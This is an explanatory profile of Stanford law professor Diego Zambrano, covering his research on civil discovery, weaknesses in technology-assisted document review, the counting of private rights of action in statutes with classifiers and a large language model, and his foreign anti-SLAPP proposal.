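# Diego A. Zambrano: civil procedure scholar at Stanford Law School

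## Career and the legal ideas behind the work

Diego A. Zambrano is a professor at Stanford Law School who studies civil procedure, the rules by which American courts handle lawsuits outside criminal law. Those rules settle who may sue, what a complaint has to contain, what evidence each side can extract from the other, and when a judge can throw the case out. Zambrano's name also appears among the authors of LegalBench, a set of 162 tasks, published in 2023, for testing how well large language models reason about law. (A large language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions.)

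Both of Zambrano's main subjects involve more text than lawyers can comfortably read, which explains the slightly unusual presence of a civil procedure scholar on an AI paper. One is discovery, the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to answer questions and hand over documents, which can number in the millions in a large case. The other is private enforcement, the use of private lawsuits to carry out public policy, instead of or alongside action by government agencies. It depends on clauses scattered through the statutes of fifty states. Zambrano's CV (2026) lists four publications with the computer scientist Neel Guha, two on discovery technology and two on state statutes.

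### From practice to Stanford

Zambrano earned a BA in government and history at the University of Virginia in 2010 and a JD at Harvard in 2013. In a profile that Stanford Law School ran when he joined its faculty, he said civil procedure was the least intuitive of his Harvard classes and that he loved it. He explained that the United States does something "no other country does": it relies on private plaintiffs to enforce its most important statutes. Procedural rules therefore determine how much civil rights or environmental law people get. Stanford Law School's current faculty page, *Diego A. Zambrano*, uses the milder phrase "distinctively American".

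From 2013 to 2016, Zambrano was an associate at Cleary Gottlieb in New York, working on transnational litigation and arbitration. According to Stanford Law School (2018), he worked on discovery motions about bank secrecy statutes and expansive subpoenas, some state-court cases, and a Supreme Court case on worldwide discovery in which the firm represented Argentina against a hedge fund. (The description fits *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital*, which Argentina lost in 2014.) That case led him to write an article, which got him thinking seriously about an academic career.

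Zambrano's CV lists no judicial clerkship, a job many American law professors hold for a year or two after law school. He went from the firm to the University of Chicago, where he was a Bigelow Fellow from 2016 to 2018 and taught legal research and writing, along with transnational litigation.

Stanford hired him as an assistant professor in the summer of 2018. He was an associate professor in December 2022, and Stanford University's *Faculty Milestone Celebration* (2026) dates both his tenure and his promotion to full professor to February 1, 2024. He was also a visiting professor at Yale Law School in 2024. He won Stanford's Barbara Allen Babcock Award for teaching in 2021, has chaired the federal courts section of the Association of American Law Schools, and is now associate dean for global programs. He has also advised pro-democracy parties in Venezuela, according to *Diego A. Zambrano*,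 a profile from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

Zambrano has been faculty director of the Neukom Center for the Rule of Law since 2023. Stanford Law School (2022) announced the center in October 2022, made possible by a gift from William Neukom, formerly Microsoft's general counsel, and Sally Neukom. The Stanford Daily's *Law school launches the Sally B. and William H. Neukom Center* (2022) reported a month later that the post of academic director was still open. The center funds research, conferences and policy labs, which are courses in which students work on a current problem for an outside client. Its work currently covers judicial independence and quality, restoring the rule of law, and private enforcement, which is Zambrano's own subject. He and Michael McConnell also lead a team at the Hoover Institution called *Justice, Rule of Law, and the Constitutional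 Order*.

### A wage-theft case

An invented lawsuit illustrates the two subjects and how they depend on each other. Suppose a cook, Ana, works fifty hours a week at a restaurant that pays her for forty. A state statute requires employers to pay for every hour worked. After fifty weeks, the restaurant owes her $10,000 for 500 unpaid hours at $20 an hour.

Whether Ana can do anything about this herself depends on whether the statute contains a private right of action, a clause that lets a private person sue someone who breaks it. In this state the clause entitles an underpaid employee to sue for double the missing wages plus attorney's fees. The fees matter as much as the doubling, since few lawyers would take a $10,000 case by the hour. Without the clause, Ana could complain to the state labor department and wait. (She might still have a claim for breach of contract, and courts do sometimes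 read a right to sue into a statute that lacks one, but she couldn't count on it.)

Ana next has to prove her claim, but the restaurant has the time-clock records and the emails in which a manager told the payroll clerk to cap everyone at forty hours. She gets them through discovery. Her lawyer sends a written request for the time records and all emails about overtime, sends written questions that the restaurant must answer under oath, and questions the manager in person, also under oath. The restaurant can do the same to Ana. If either side holds back what a request covers, the judge can order it to comply and penalize it for refusing.

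A document request to one restaurant covers a few boxes of paper, but a chain with a thousand branches has an enormous amount of email, and someone has to decide which messages the request covers. When lawyers use machine learning to do this, they call it technology-assisted review, or TAR.

All of this assumes that the judge doesn't dismiss the case early. The restaurant will probably ask for dismissal at the outset, and if the judge agrees, Ana may never see the emails. So a seemingly minor rule about how much detail a complaint needs can determine whether the wage statute helps her.

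The labor department could also act against the restaurant. Its inspectors could use the department's own powers to demand payroll records, order back pay for every cook, and collect a fine for the state, and Ana would not need a lawyer. But the department chooses which cases to bring, the legislature sets its budget, and the governor may dislike the statute, so it may never get to her case. A private suit needs no official's permission. However, Ana's lawyer works for Ana and for the fee, and has no duty to consider what enforcement would be best for the state. A restaurant that broke no law may also settle because discovery would cost more.

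### Classifiers, precision and recall

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many statutes give people like Ana the right to sue. Reading them all is slow, so the researcher uses a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, in this case statutes that contain a private right of action and statutes that don't. Traditional classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled by hand. A large language model can attempt the same job from a written instruction.

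If 10 of 100 statutes contain a private right of action and the classifier flags 12, eight of them correctly, then it has wrongly flagged four statutes and missed two.

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

The two usually pull against each other. Many classifiers give each text a score, and the user chooses how high a score has to be before the text counts as flagged. With the same 100 statutes, three choices might give:

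| Setting | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% |
| Loose | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% |

Accuracy, the share of the 100 statutes that the program labels correctly, is a poor guide when the category is rare. A useless program that flags nothing would still label 90 of the 100 correctly.

Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on the task. Someone who only wants a count can use the middle setting, which reports 12 when the true number is 10, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. In Ana's lawsuit, the two missed items might be the manager's emails, and correct hits elsewhere wouldn't make up for missing them. Recall is also harder to check than precision. A person can measure precision by reading the 12 flagged statutes, but measuring recall requires looking for misses among the 88 that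 the program set aside, or a sample of them. In a lawsuit, the side running the search also has an interest in not finding the emails.

### Courts, dictators and unwritten rules

Zambrano has also written a good deal outside discovery and private enforcement. His 2019 paper *Federal Expansion and the Decay of State Courts* divides the history of American courts into three eras. From 1789 to 1875, state courts were the main trial courts, even for claims under federal law. From 1875 to about 1980, federal claims moved to federal courts, while reformers tried, with less success, to leave state claims to state courts. Since then, he argues, the federal government has been pulling big state-law cases, especially class actions, into federal court.

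State courts still hear nearly seventeen million civil cases a year, against fewer than 300,000 in federal court, but the money is in the federal ones. Zambrano reports that the median federal damages award rose from $8,000 in 1980 to $60,000 in 2015 and the mean from $544,000 to $1.4 million, while three quarters of state-court cases involve awards under $5,000. (Consumer prices nearly tripled over those years. If the figures are in the dollars of their day, the median far outran inflation and the mean did not.)

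In the article, Zambrano argues that once large companies can move their cases to federal court, they stop caring whether state courts work well, and legislatures lose the lobby that used to press for court funding. The remaining litigants are in family, employment and consumer disputes. State courts also come to favor plaintiffs, which gives companies another argument for moving more cases to federal court. Zambrano offers this as one neglected cause among several, alongside state austerity and balanced-budget rules. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because austerity alone could also explain why state-court budgets have grown more slowly than federal ones since 1982. The National Civil Justice Institute, a nonprofit that trial lawyers founded, gave the article its 2023 Civil Justice Scholarship Award.

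*Foreign Dictators in U.S. Court* has had the most visible effect on lawmakers. (The CV dates it to 2021, the journal to 2022.) Foreign governments are mostly immune from suit in American courts but can sue there freely, and Zambrano collects cases in which authoritarian governments or their stand-ins used that freedom against critics. In 2016, for example, a senior Venezuelan government official sued the *Wall Street Journal* for defamation after the paper tied him to the drug trade. A newspaper suing such an official for harassing its reporters would probably have lost on immunity. Zambrano's proposed remedies include a "foreign sovereign anti-SLAPP statute". A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to wear a critic down with cost and delay, and many states already let defendants get such suits dismissed early. Zambrano (2023) made the same argument in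 testimony to a congressional commission on China, blaming procedural rules that make filing very easy.

On March 4, 2026, Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines, the *End Foreign Abuse of United States Courts Act*, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Under the bill, a defendant would have 60 days after receiving the complaint to show that the suit comes from a covered foreign party and targets political opinion or protected speech. Discovery would then stop, with limited exceptions, and the judge would have 90 days to rule. The suit could continue only if the plaintiff produced evidence for every element of the claim at that stage. A plaintiff who lost would normally pay the defendant's legal fees.

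Zambrano's CV describes the article's proposal as the basis for the bill. According to Stanford Law School's *From Policy Lab to Proposed Federal Legislation* (2026), Zambrano ran a policy lab in 2023–24 in which three students helped draft the legislation with Senator Jeanne Shaheen's staff. The senators' announcement, published by Shaheen's office as *Shaheen, Cassidy Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Crack Down on Foreign Lawfare*, does not mention Zambrano or Stanford, but it uses the article's label, "Foreign Sovereign Anti-SLAPP statute", which is probably not a coincidence.

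In their announcement, Shaheen and Cassidy present the bill as aimed at foreign governments and their proxies, but it also covers any citizen of a listed country who is not a permanent resident living in the United States, whether or not a government is behind the suit. Zambrano had concluded in the article that courts could not easily apply a general test for dictatorship. The bill instead relies on the executive branch's existing list of foreign adversaries and on findings by the Secretary of State to determine which countries it covers.

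In 2024 Zambrano joined Richard Marcus, James Pfander and Martin Redish as an author of the eighth edition of *Civil Procedure: A Modern Approach*, a casebook, which is a textbook that teaches American law students through edited court decisions. In *The Unwritten Norms of Civil Procedure*, an article published the same year, Zambrano argues that lawyers and judges apply, stretch or ignore the federal courts' more than eighty written rules according to shared habits. Judges seldom punish lawyers for frivolous filings, for example, even where the rule plainly allows it. Judges who handle thousands of related suits together tend to regard anything short of a settlement of all the suits as a failure, and they bend the rules to get one.

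Zambrano wants reformers to use such norms because changing the formal rules is slow. Allan Erbsen reviewed a draft of the article in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend work they admire. He liked it but saw two problems. Informal norms can override rights that the written law gives people, in favor of whatever a small professional elite prefers. They also depend on judges and lawyers caring what their colleagues think of them, which Erbsen doubts will last if the profession splits into political camps.

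## Discovery and the machines that search documents

Lawyers and judges have argued about discovery for decades, mostly about what it costs. Judges Thomas Hardiman and Amul Thapar went as far as proposing to abolish it for cases worth less than $500,000. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), Zambrano replies that such critics measure the cost against the wrong thing. (The article is in volume 119 of the *Michigan Law Review*, although Zambrano's CV prints 120.)

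### A subpoena for private plaintiffs

Zambrano argues that when plaintiffs sue under a statute Congress meant private people to enforce, discovery is an outsourced version of an agency's subpoena power. Congress could have given enforcement to an agency, which could have demanded documents and testimony without asking a judge first. Private plaintiffs who do the agency's job need a similar power. Lawyers usually defend discovery on other grounds, which Zambrano accepts but considers incomplete in these cases. They say it makes court results more accurate, lets ordinary plaintiffs obtain documents that only the company holds, and helps both sides settle by showing how strong the case is.

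Private plaintiffs do much of the enforcement. They bring 98% of the suits under the main federal law against job discrimination, and they brought about 90% of federal antitrust cases between 1975 and 2012. The Labor Department investigates fewer than 1% of the employers covered by the federal wage law each year, so a cook like Ana could wait a long time for an inspector. The proof in such cases also tends to be in the defendant's files. Employers rarely write down that they turned someone away because of race, and cartel members go to great lengths to hide their collusion.

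A private plaintiff's discovery request works much like an agency's subpoena. Both the plaintiff and the agency can demand a wide range of documents without a judge's approval, and a judge steps in only if the recipient objects. The recipient normally pays for the search. Until 1970, the federal rules required a party to show a judge good cause before getting documents. The rulemakers dropped that requirement around the time Congress was passing many of the civil rights and environmental laws that rely on private suits.

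Zambrano notes several differences between private plaintiffs and agencies. An agency can open an investigation because of a newspaper article, while a plaintiff has to file a complaint and often survive a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs also lack an agency's democratic legitimacy, though Zambrano argues that Congress gave them some by choosing to empower them.

If he is right, a judge deciding whether discovery costs too much should ask what a comparable agency investigation would cost and achieve, and give that comparison more weight than the amount at stake. The documents and depositions in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, a sexual harassment case worth less than $500,000, led to widespread changes in workplace policies. The two judges' proposal would have allowed no discovery in that case.

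Zambrano also doubts that discovery costs are as high as people claim. In the studies he collects, more than half of federal civil cases involve little or no discovery, and the median defendant spends 3.3% of the amount at stake on it. Fewer than 5% of cases have high costs, but in those cases discovery can cost 32% or more of the amount at stake.

His main example is a lawsuit by Disney shareholders over $140 million that the company paid a departing executive. Discovery produced 9,000 pages of transcripts. Disney's board and several competitors reformed their governance because of what came out, and the disclosures informed new federal securities rules. On the usual view, the discovery was still a waste, because Disney won at trial in 2005. The case is good evidence that discovery can change behavior outside the courtroom, but weaker evidence for Zambrano's theory of legitimacy, because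 the shareholders sued in a Delaware court over directors' duties under state law, and Congress had delegated nothing to them. Zambrano admits that the theory covers only private-enforcement statutes and that he uses other kinds of cases to illustrate the effects. He also doesn't claim that the current amount of discovery is right, which leaves the main empirical question open.

Robin Effron reviewed a draft in Jotwell and called it pathbreaking, but asked whether a general theory of discovery can leave out so much of what federal courts do, including mass injury suits. Applying the same rules whatever a case is about is also a point of pride in American procedure. Zambrano responds that the discovery rules already let judges adjust to the case. Effron thought this response satisfactory but too modest, because if discovery is a regulatory tool in its own right, there's no reason to expect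 the same approach to suit every case.

### Courts without lawyers

The theory assumes that the plaintiff has a lawyer who knows what to ask for. In *Missing Discovery in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), Zambrano examines state courts, where that assumption often fails. Many of their cases concern debts, evictions, families or unemployment benefits, and often at least one side has no lawyer.

Zambrano compares discovery rules in seven large states, including California and New York. Most of these states allow no discovery in small-claims cases, but four of the seven allow it in eviction cases.

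A tenant without a lawyer will struggle with complicated discovery rules, and a landlord who has one could bury the tenant in requests. But without discovery, the tenant may never see the records that would support a defense, and a landlord who routinely breaks the law has less to fear. Zambrano proposes a compromise that would require only sophisticated parties to disclose documents, limit disclosure to documents that matter to the case, and allow full discovery only if the alleged wrongdoing reaches beyond the dispute. In practice, landlords and debt collectors would have to put the relevant documents in a file open to the public.

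The comparison with agencies is weaker here because an agency employs people who can read what it collects. Zambrano concedes that a tenant without a lawyer often can't tell which page matters, so he hopes publicity might lead landlords to clean up their practices rather than expose them. Jay Tidmarsh, reviewing a draft in Jotwell, admired the design but pointed out that Zambrano expects only modest gains in accuracy. Tidmarsh added that making an unjust system less unjust doesn't make it just. Because the expected gains in accuracy are modest, the case for open files depends on a regulatory effect of uncertain strength. Zambrano's idea of treating state courts as laboratories would be one way to measure that effect.

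### How the software finds documents

Large commercial and civil rights cases involve more documents than anyone can read. Around 2010, lawyers began to use technology-assisted review (TAR) software for part of the reading, and in 2012 a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, approved its use in a widely noticed decision. Judges relied on two studies that found some of the software at least as accurate as human reviewers. Courts still rely on those studies, although they are now old and have critics.

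Zambrano's collaboration with computer scientists began with research on discovery. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examine how a TAR search can go wrong, by accident or on purpose. Neel Guha and Peter Henderson were both working toward a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford. The three borrowed their method from computer security, where researchers look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

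In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), for example, three Black New Yorkers challenged a policy that reserved half the apartments in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived in the area. They argued that the policy kept the city segregated. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker ordered the City to collect documents from 50 officials. The City's reviewers started by reading the documents one at a time. After the plaintiffs complained about the pace, Parker told the City to switch to technology-assisted review (TAR).

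A TAR search starts with a seed set, a batch of documents that lawyers have labeled relevant or irrelevant. The City used the documents it had already read as its seed set, then labeled several more rounds of documents. The software trains a model on those labels to score each remaining document by how closely it resembles the relevant ones. Lawyers can then read down the ranking or choose a cut-off score.

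Many systems repeat this over several rounds, in one of two ways. In simple active learning, the software often selects the documents whose labels are least certain, lawyers label them, and the model retrains until it is accurate enough to label the rest. In continuous active learning, lawyers review the highest-ranked documents and the software updates the ranking with their corrections, until hardly any relevant documents appear. Lawyers compare deciding when to stop to making popcorn, where you stop once the popping slows. They risk missing relevant documents if they stop too early and paying people to read irrelevant ones if they stop too late.

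The last step is validation, in which lawyers label a random sample of documents by hand and compare their labels with the software's results. They report precision and recall, and commonly treat recall of 70% to 80% as good enough. Under a careful protocol, they also sample the documents that the software rejected.

The plaintiffs in *Winfield* argued that the City's reviewers had labeled documents using too narrow a view of relevance and had trained the software to do the same. They had some grounds for suspicion, because a production error had let them read two documents that the City had withheld as irrelevant. And when Parker asked the City to justify withholding a sample of 80 documents as privileged, it stood by its original claim for only 20. Cost was also an issue, since the City had spent more than $350,000 reviewing some 100,000 documents and estimated that the plaintiffs' additional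 search terms would cost about $248,000.

Parker reviewed the City's account of its training process in private. According to eDiscovery Daily's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*, Parker found no evidence of gross negligence or unreasonableness and refused to give the plaintiffs details of the process. But the City had to hand over the disputed documents and a random sample of 300 others that it had marked irrelevant.

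Unlike private litigants, the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers can look at the irrelevant documents without first winning a motion, because their model agreements allow it. On this point, private discovery is clearly weaker than the agency power Zambrano compares it to.

### Six ways a search can fail

Guha and colleagues name six weaknesses: biased seed sets, corrupted documents, hidden stratification, badly chosen stopping points, weak validation measures, and unequal access to benchmarks.

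A seed set is biased if it leaves out or misrepresents some kind of document that the software will later process, which leads the model to make more mistakes on that kind. Similarly, commercial speech recognition made more errors with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English than with Californian speakers, probably because the training recordings contained too little speech from the first group. Later rounds of active learning may not correct the document model's errors, because a group of documents that it ranks low may never reach a lawyer who could correct the ranking.

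The computer science literature discusses the problem of corrupted documents under the names data poisoning and adversarial examples. Someone can alter documents so that the model misclassifies them or learns the wrong patterns. Carelessness can have much the same effect, for instance when outdated scanning software garbles the text or nobody removes thousands of duplicates.

Hidden stratification means that a model does well on average but badly on a group that nobody is checking separately. For instance, models that read chest X-rays often failed on patients without a chest drain, apparently because they relied on the drain as a clue. In discovery, this can happen when one model handles several requests at once and documents on a big topic far outnumber those on a small one.

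Suppose Ana's restaurant belongs to a large chain. Her lawyer requests time records (topic A) and emails about capping hours (topic B), and the chain uses one model for both.

| Topic | Relevant documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: time records | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| B: emails about the cap | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

The chain can truthfully report 86% recall, comfortably above the usual threshold, even though Ana's lawyer gets only five of the hundred emails that might win the case.

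How often this happens is uncertain. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who developed a leading form of continuous active learning, found in simulations that the method reached high recall on each part of a topic. Guha and colleagues cite that result but want tests on more kinds of data before anyone concludes that TAR avoids the problem.

They ran a small experiment on when to stop reviewing documents, based on a patent case between Qualcomm and Broadcom in which Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 crucial emails, though no TAR was involved. They hid two relevant documents among 1,329 irrelevant ones, gave a simple active learning system one of the two as its seed, and labeled one document per round. The system misclassified the other with high confidence until about the 400th round, so anyone who had stopped at 300 would have missed it. Reading in random order would take about 665 documents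 on average, so the system still did better than chance. As they acknowledge, the experiment used one simple model and one target document, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how common it is.

Weak validation measures have caused trouble in real cases. In *Epic v. Apple*, 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents that Apple produced were versions of one automatic email about iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could report recall above 75% even if it had found only 57% of everything else. The arithmetic is correct, because if the other 1.6 million documents were 57% of what existed, there were about 2.8 million of them. Adding the 2.2 million emails gives 3.8 million found out of 5 million, or 76%. Guha and colleagues note, in the court protocols they published alongside the article, that the final order excluded from the calculation any document making up more than 2% of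 the collection.

In an airline antitrust case, the validation figures put precision at 58%, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents that the plaintiffs received were relevant.

Access to benchmarks, which are collections of labeled documents for testing software, is unequal. A company that is frequently sued can keep the labeled documents from old cases and learn what each program misses. Its opponents must rely on public collections, which are small and dated. The most realistic one that Zambrano and his coauthors could find came from a research competition held between 2008 and 2010, and used tobacco company documents and mock complaints.

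### How much abuse to expect

Several legal scholars had already warned about these problems. David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach worried that automated discovery could lead to more abuse than human review and be harder to oversee. They also worried that lawyers could gradually cede control to technologists and that disputes could become battles between experts. Seth Endo argued that automated discovery can give the parties less say in the process and encourage gamesmanship. Dana Remus pointed out that lawyers train the software, so aggressive lawyers can carry on as before. Defense lawyers complained that plaintiffs were using demands for transparency to drive up costs.

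Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but narrower than these critics feared. Deliberately altering documents is already punishable, whether or not software is involved. An attack on the software is also hard to carry out successfully, because documents the search misses may surface in a deposition or another search, which is how Broadcom caught Qualcomm. A well-informed opponent can negotiate safeguards in advance.

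Their argument is weaker for conduct that breaks no clear rule. A party can have an innocent reason for combining requests, stopping early or reporting only overall recall. The authors expect most of the trouble to be of this kind. They return to it in *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* (2023), a chapter in a book that Engstrom edited.

Deterrence also depends on detection. The authors observe that courts rarely punish discovery violations, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure compliance, and that some technical manipulation would be very hard to prove. They also say there isn't enough data to know how often parties abuse TAR. "Narrower than feared" is therefore a reasonable judgment about incentives, but it could be wrong.

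Their main remedy is for parties to report recall separately for each request or type of document, which would expose the 5% in Ana's case immediately. They acknowledge that sample size limits this in practice. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 10,000 documents contains about 100 relevant ones, and only about ten of those would concern topic B. Ten documents are enough to detect very low recall, but not to distinguish 60% from 80%.

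They also want parties either to negotiate more disclosure about how the software prepares and reads text or to let an independent expert inspect the system under a duty of confidentiality. They do not call for full disclosure, because heavy disclosure duties could make TAR so expensive that parties avoid it. They suggest that smaller plaintiffs could copy an existing protocol, such as the one from a price-fixing case over broiler chickens, which tests the search on a sample of 3,000 documents. In the longer term, they propose shared benchmarks built from real lawsuits, perhaps run by the government, which already tests face recognition software this way.

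### Searching with a large language model

In the 2022 article, Guha and colleagues briefly mention models that need only a description of the documents they should find, with no rounds of labeling, as a possible defense against corrupted training data. They didn't know whether such models would perform well enough, and no commercial TAR product seemed to use one at the time. Lawyers can now try this approach with a large language model (LLM).

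The federal rules require a "reasonable inquiry", and courts usually defer to the producing side's choice of search method. Neither principle depends on the type of software, so a party could defend an LLM search much as it would defend older TAR, by sampling the results and reporting recall. But the rulings collected in the paper concern older systems and don't settle whether the other side may see the instructions a lawyer gave the model. A party would probably claim that these are protected legal work, as New York City did with its training materials in *Winfield*.

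LLMs should reduce some of the six weaknesses. An LLM that works from a description needs no seed set and uses less training data from the case, so there is less to corrupt, although bad scans and misleading text in documents can still cause errors. Each request can have its own instruction, so a large topic need not keep the model from finding documents on a small one. If the model reads every document, nobody has to decide when to stop the review. But lawyers may try to save money by first narrowing the collection with search terms, which can remove relevant documents before the model reads them.

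The *Winfield* plaintiffs' complaint would still apply after the change of software, because a lawyer with a narrow view of relevance can write that view into the instructions. Validation is no easier, since any program can find 86% of the relevant documents overall but only 5% of those on one topic. A company can still test its method privately on labeled documents from twenty old lawsuits, while Ana's lawyer has no comparable documents to test it on.

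## Private enforcement: counting the laws that let people sue

In the United States, private plaintiffs like Ana do much of the enforcement that most countries leave to government agencies. Sean Farhang reported in *Litigation and Reform* (2011) that private parties litigated about 97% of the more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over the previous decade.

A legislature that wants people to obey a statute could instead hire inspectors and tell them what to prioritize. Farhang, a political scientist at Berkeley, traces the use of private lawsuits to rivalry between the parties. Congress writes the statutes, but the president runs the agencies. When the other party holds the White House, a majority in Congress has reason to expect weak enforcement, so it turns to private plaintiffs, whom the president can't instruct or defund. To get lawyers to take the cases, Congress often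 adds fee-shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer, or multiplies the damages. Farhang found about 300 federal provisions with such incentives.

The same logic should apply in Ana's state. If the legislature thinks the governor will underfund the labor department, it can write a wage statute that lets cooks sue. The fifty states, each with its own legislature and governor, should be a good place to test the theory, but until recently nobody knew how many private rights of action they had.

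### Fifty state codes

Zambrano, Guha and colleagues, in *Private Enforcement in the States* (2023), set out to count them. (The colleagues were Austin Peters and Jeffrey Xia, then also Stanford students.)

Legal search engines are bad at counting private rights of action. No single phrase picks out every such right, and a search for "private right of action" may give the number of hits only as "10,000+". If one section of a code contains several rights to sue, the search engine counts it once. Many phrases that look promising also mislead. A clause about who "may bring an action" may empower only the attorney general, set a filing deadline, or deny private people the right to sue. The codes are also too long for anyone to read in full. Guha and Zambrano (2024), in *The State Statutes Project*, measure the fifty state codes for 2021 at about 440 million words, which would take one person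 nearly fifteen years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute.

The 2023 team obtained every state's code from 2003 to 2020 through a legal technology company and used the codes to train a traditional supervised classifier, which learns from hand-labeled examples and usually needs hundreds or thousands of them. The team spent more than a year tuning the model and reviewing its results.

They conservatively estimate that state law contains more than 3,500 private rights of action, and their upper estimate is around 10,000. The second figure is nearly three times the first, so the study gives a good idea of the scale but not a precise count.

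Zambrano and colleagues compare these totals with Farhang's count of 300 federal provisions and describe the state system as even more sprawling than the federal one. The states together do have more provisions, but totals of 3,500 and 10,000 average only 70 and 200 per state, both below Farhang's 300. Farhang also counted only federal provisions that came with extra incentives, so a full federal count would be higher.

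Zambrano has since made such a count with a large language model. Baronia, Lucky and Zambrano (2026), in *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*, split the United States Code into 163,057 subsections and used thirty search phrases from the state research to narrow them to 3,324. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old when the article came out, then flagged 618 as containing a private right of action. Three reviewers with legal training read 139 of the 618 and agreed with the model on 86, a precision of 61.8%. Applying that rate to all 618 gives an estimate of 382 federal provisions.

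The same model and instructions had scored 97% on the LegalBench version of the task. Much of the drop comes from how rare the provisions are. If the estimate of 382 is right, the model wrongly flagged 236 (8%) of the roughly 2,940 subsections that contained no private right of action, but those errors make up more than a third of everything it flagged. The reviewers read only flagged subsections, so the estimate corrects for false alarms but not for provisions that the search phrases or the model missed.

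States differ from Congress more clearly in what their statutes cover and how casually legislatures change them. Nearly every state lets private people sue over antitrust violations, unpaid wages and various environmental harms. States also let people sue over veterinary care, gravedigging, waste disposal, privacy and the police. The number of private rights of action grew fastest in Utah, New Hampshire, Connecticut, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which have little in common politically.

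Mississippi used to let people sue if someone disclosed their confidential drunk-driving records. In 2012 a state court decided a case about other parts of the same statute, in which nobody had invoked or questioned the right to sue. The legislature then amended the statute and removed the right, apparently in response to the case and with little debate. Zambrano and his coauthors found no press coverage of the change. They know of no federal private right of action that disappeared so quietly, but they found similar disappearances in other states.

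### Testing Farhang's theory

The team used counts for each state over time to test whether legislatures add more private rights of action when the other party controls the executive. They found no statistically meaningful link between divided government and the adoption of these rights. Democratic or Republican control of the legislature made no detectable difference either.

In the states, each party may add private suits on the subjects it favors, which could explain why the total across all subjects shows no link with party. Burbank and Farhang (2021) found that Republicans in Congress are far more likely than Democrats to oppose private suits that enforce business regulation, but embrace them for socially conservative causes.

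A null result is also hard to interpret when the counts are estimates. Suppose a state has 100 private rights of action, and its legislature adds two a year under unified government and three a year under divided government. Farhang could fairly cite that 50% difference in adoption as support. But if the classifier's total for each year is typically off by five, perhaps because legislators reworded or renumbered old sections, one extra provision a year would be impossible to detect in any single state. It would be barely detectable even in data pooled from fifty states over eighteen years.

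Constant errors matter less. A classifier that always misses three provisions in ten will undercount them, but its total will still rise and fall at about the right times. An error that varies with politics would be the worst kind. If divided governments tended to pass long compromise bills with unusual wording, the classifier could miss the provisions that would have supported the theory.

Counting also gives a clause about gravedigging the same weight as one about wages. Farhang's theory concerns provisions that legislators expect people to use, and fee-shifting and multiplied damages are the usual signs of that expectation. In the 2023 results, some of the team's measures of fee and damages clauses gave the theory a little support, but their preferred measures did not. The study therefore makes a large effect on the total number of provisions unlikely, but a modest effect is still possible,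 as is one limited to the most important provisions. The study is not evidence against Farhang's account of Congress, which the team accepts.

Xia, Zambrano and colleagues have several ideas about why the states might differ. In a later summary of the research, they point out that many states split enforcement between the governor and a separately elected attorney general, which makes it harder for legislators to predict how strong enforcement will be. If this is the reason, a version of Farhang's theory might still hold, because legislators could be using private suits to get around an official they distrust. The test would be whether legislators authorize more private suits when the attorney general belongs to the other party.

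Another possible explanation is that states copy model laws drafted by national organizations, many of which include a private right of action. More than forty states adopted a model act on athletes' agents, for example. A legislature that adopts the whole text also adopts the right to sue, whichever party is in power. Copying would also mean that one committee's drafting choice is counted forty times. This is probably the easiest explanation to check, because a computer can compare the wording of statutes.

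The authors also suggest that state agencies are weaker than federal ones, with tighter budgets, less secure civil servants and fewer outside groups watching them, so state legislators have more to gain from private suits. That might explain why states have so many of these provisions, but it doesn't explain as well why Utah has added them faster than most.

### The 2026 book

In *How Americans Enforce the Law* (2026), a book from Stanford University Press, Zambrano looks much further back for the origins of private enforcement. Medieval English "penal statutes" set a penalty for breaking a regulation and let a private person sue for it and often keep a share. The American colonies adopted the practice and used it more heavily. In 1699, the English economist Charles Davenant wrote that lawmakers let private people profit from penalties "to stir up the People to put the Laws in Execution".

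Zambrano argues that twentieth-century procedure turned these scattered clauses into a system of mass litigation. Broad discovery, which he had already likened to an agency's subpoena power, let plaintiffs get evidence from the companies they sued. Class actions let them combine claims too small to bring alone. Ana can find a lawyer to sue for $10,000 and double damages, but a cook who is owed $200 probably can't, unless a class action combines that claim with a thousand others.

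This history is compatible with Farhang's theory, because an inherited habit can explain why American legislators thought of private suits at all, while party conflict can explain why Congress authorized them at particular moments.

The publisher's description of the book says that American statutes contain "more than 10,000" private rights of action. That figure probably comes from the 2023 study, which Baronia and colleagues cite for the claim that the states have more than ten thousand, in addition to more than 350 federal ones. But when Zambrano and his coauthors summarized the study in 2023, they gave around 10,000 as their upper estimate. Adding the federal provisions would bring that upper estimate slightly above 10,000, but "more than 10,000" makes it sound like a minimum. "At least 3,500, and perhaps 10,000" would be safer.

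Zambrano thinks private suits work well in employment law but that people have "weaponized" them in environmental law. He offers a framework for deciding when they serve the public and when they can undermine democracy.

The difference between the two fields probably comes largely from what plaintiffs want. An underpaid cook wants money and normally gets it only with a decent claim. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under the Clean Air Act, and usually seek an order to stop the violation, plus their legal costs. For someone who wants to stop a building or a railway, the delay caused by a suit may matter more than the judgment, so even a losing suit can help them.

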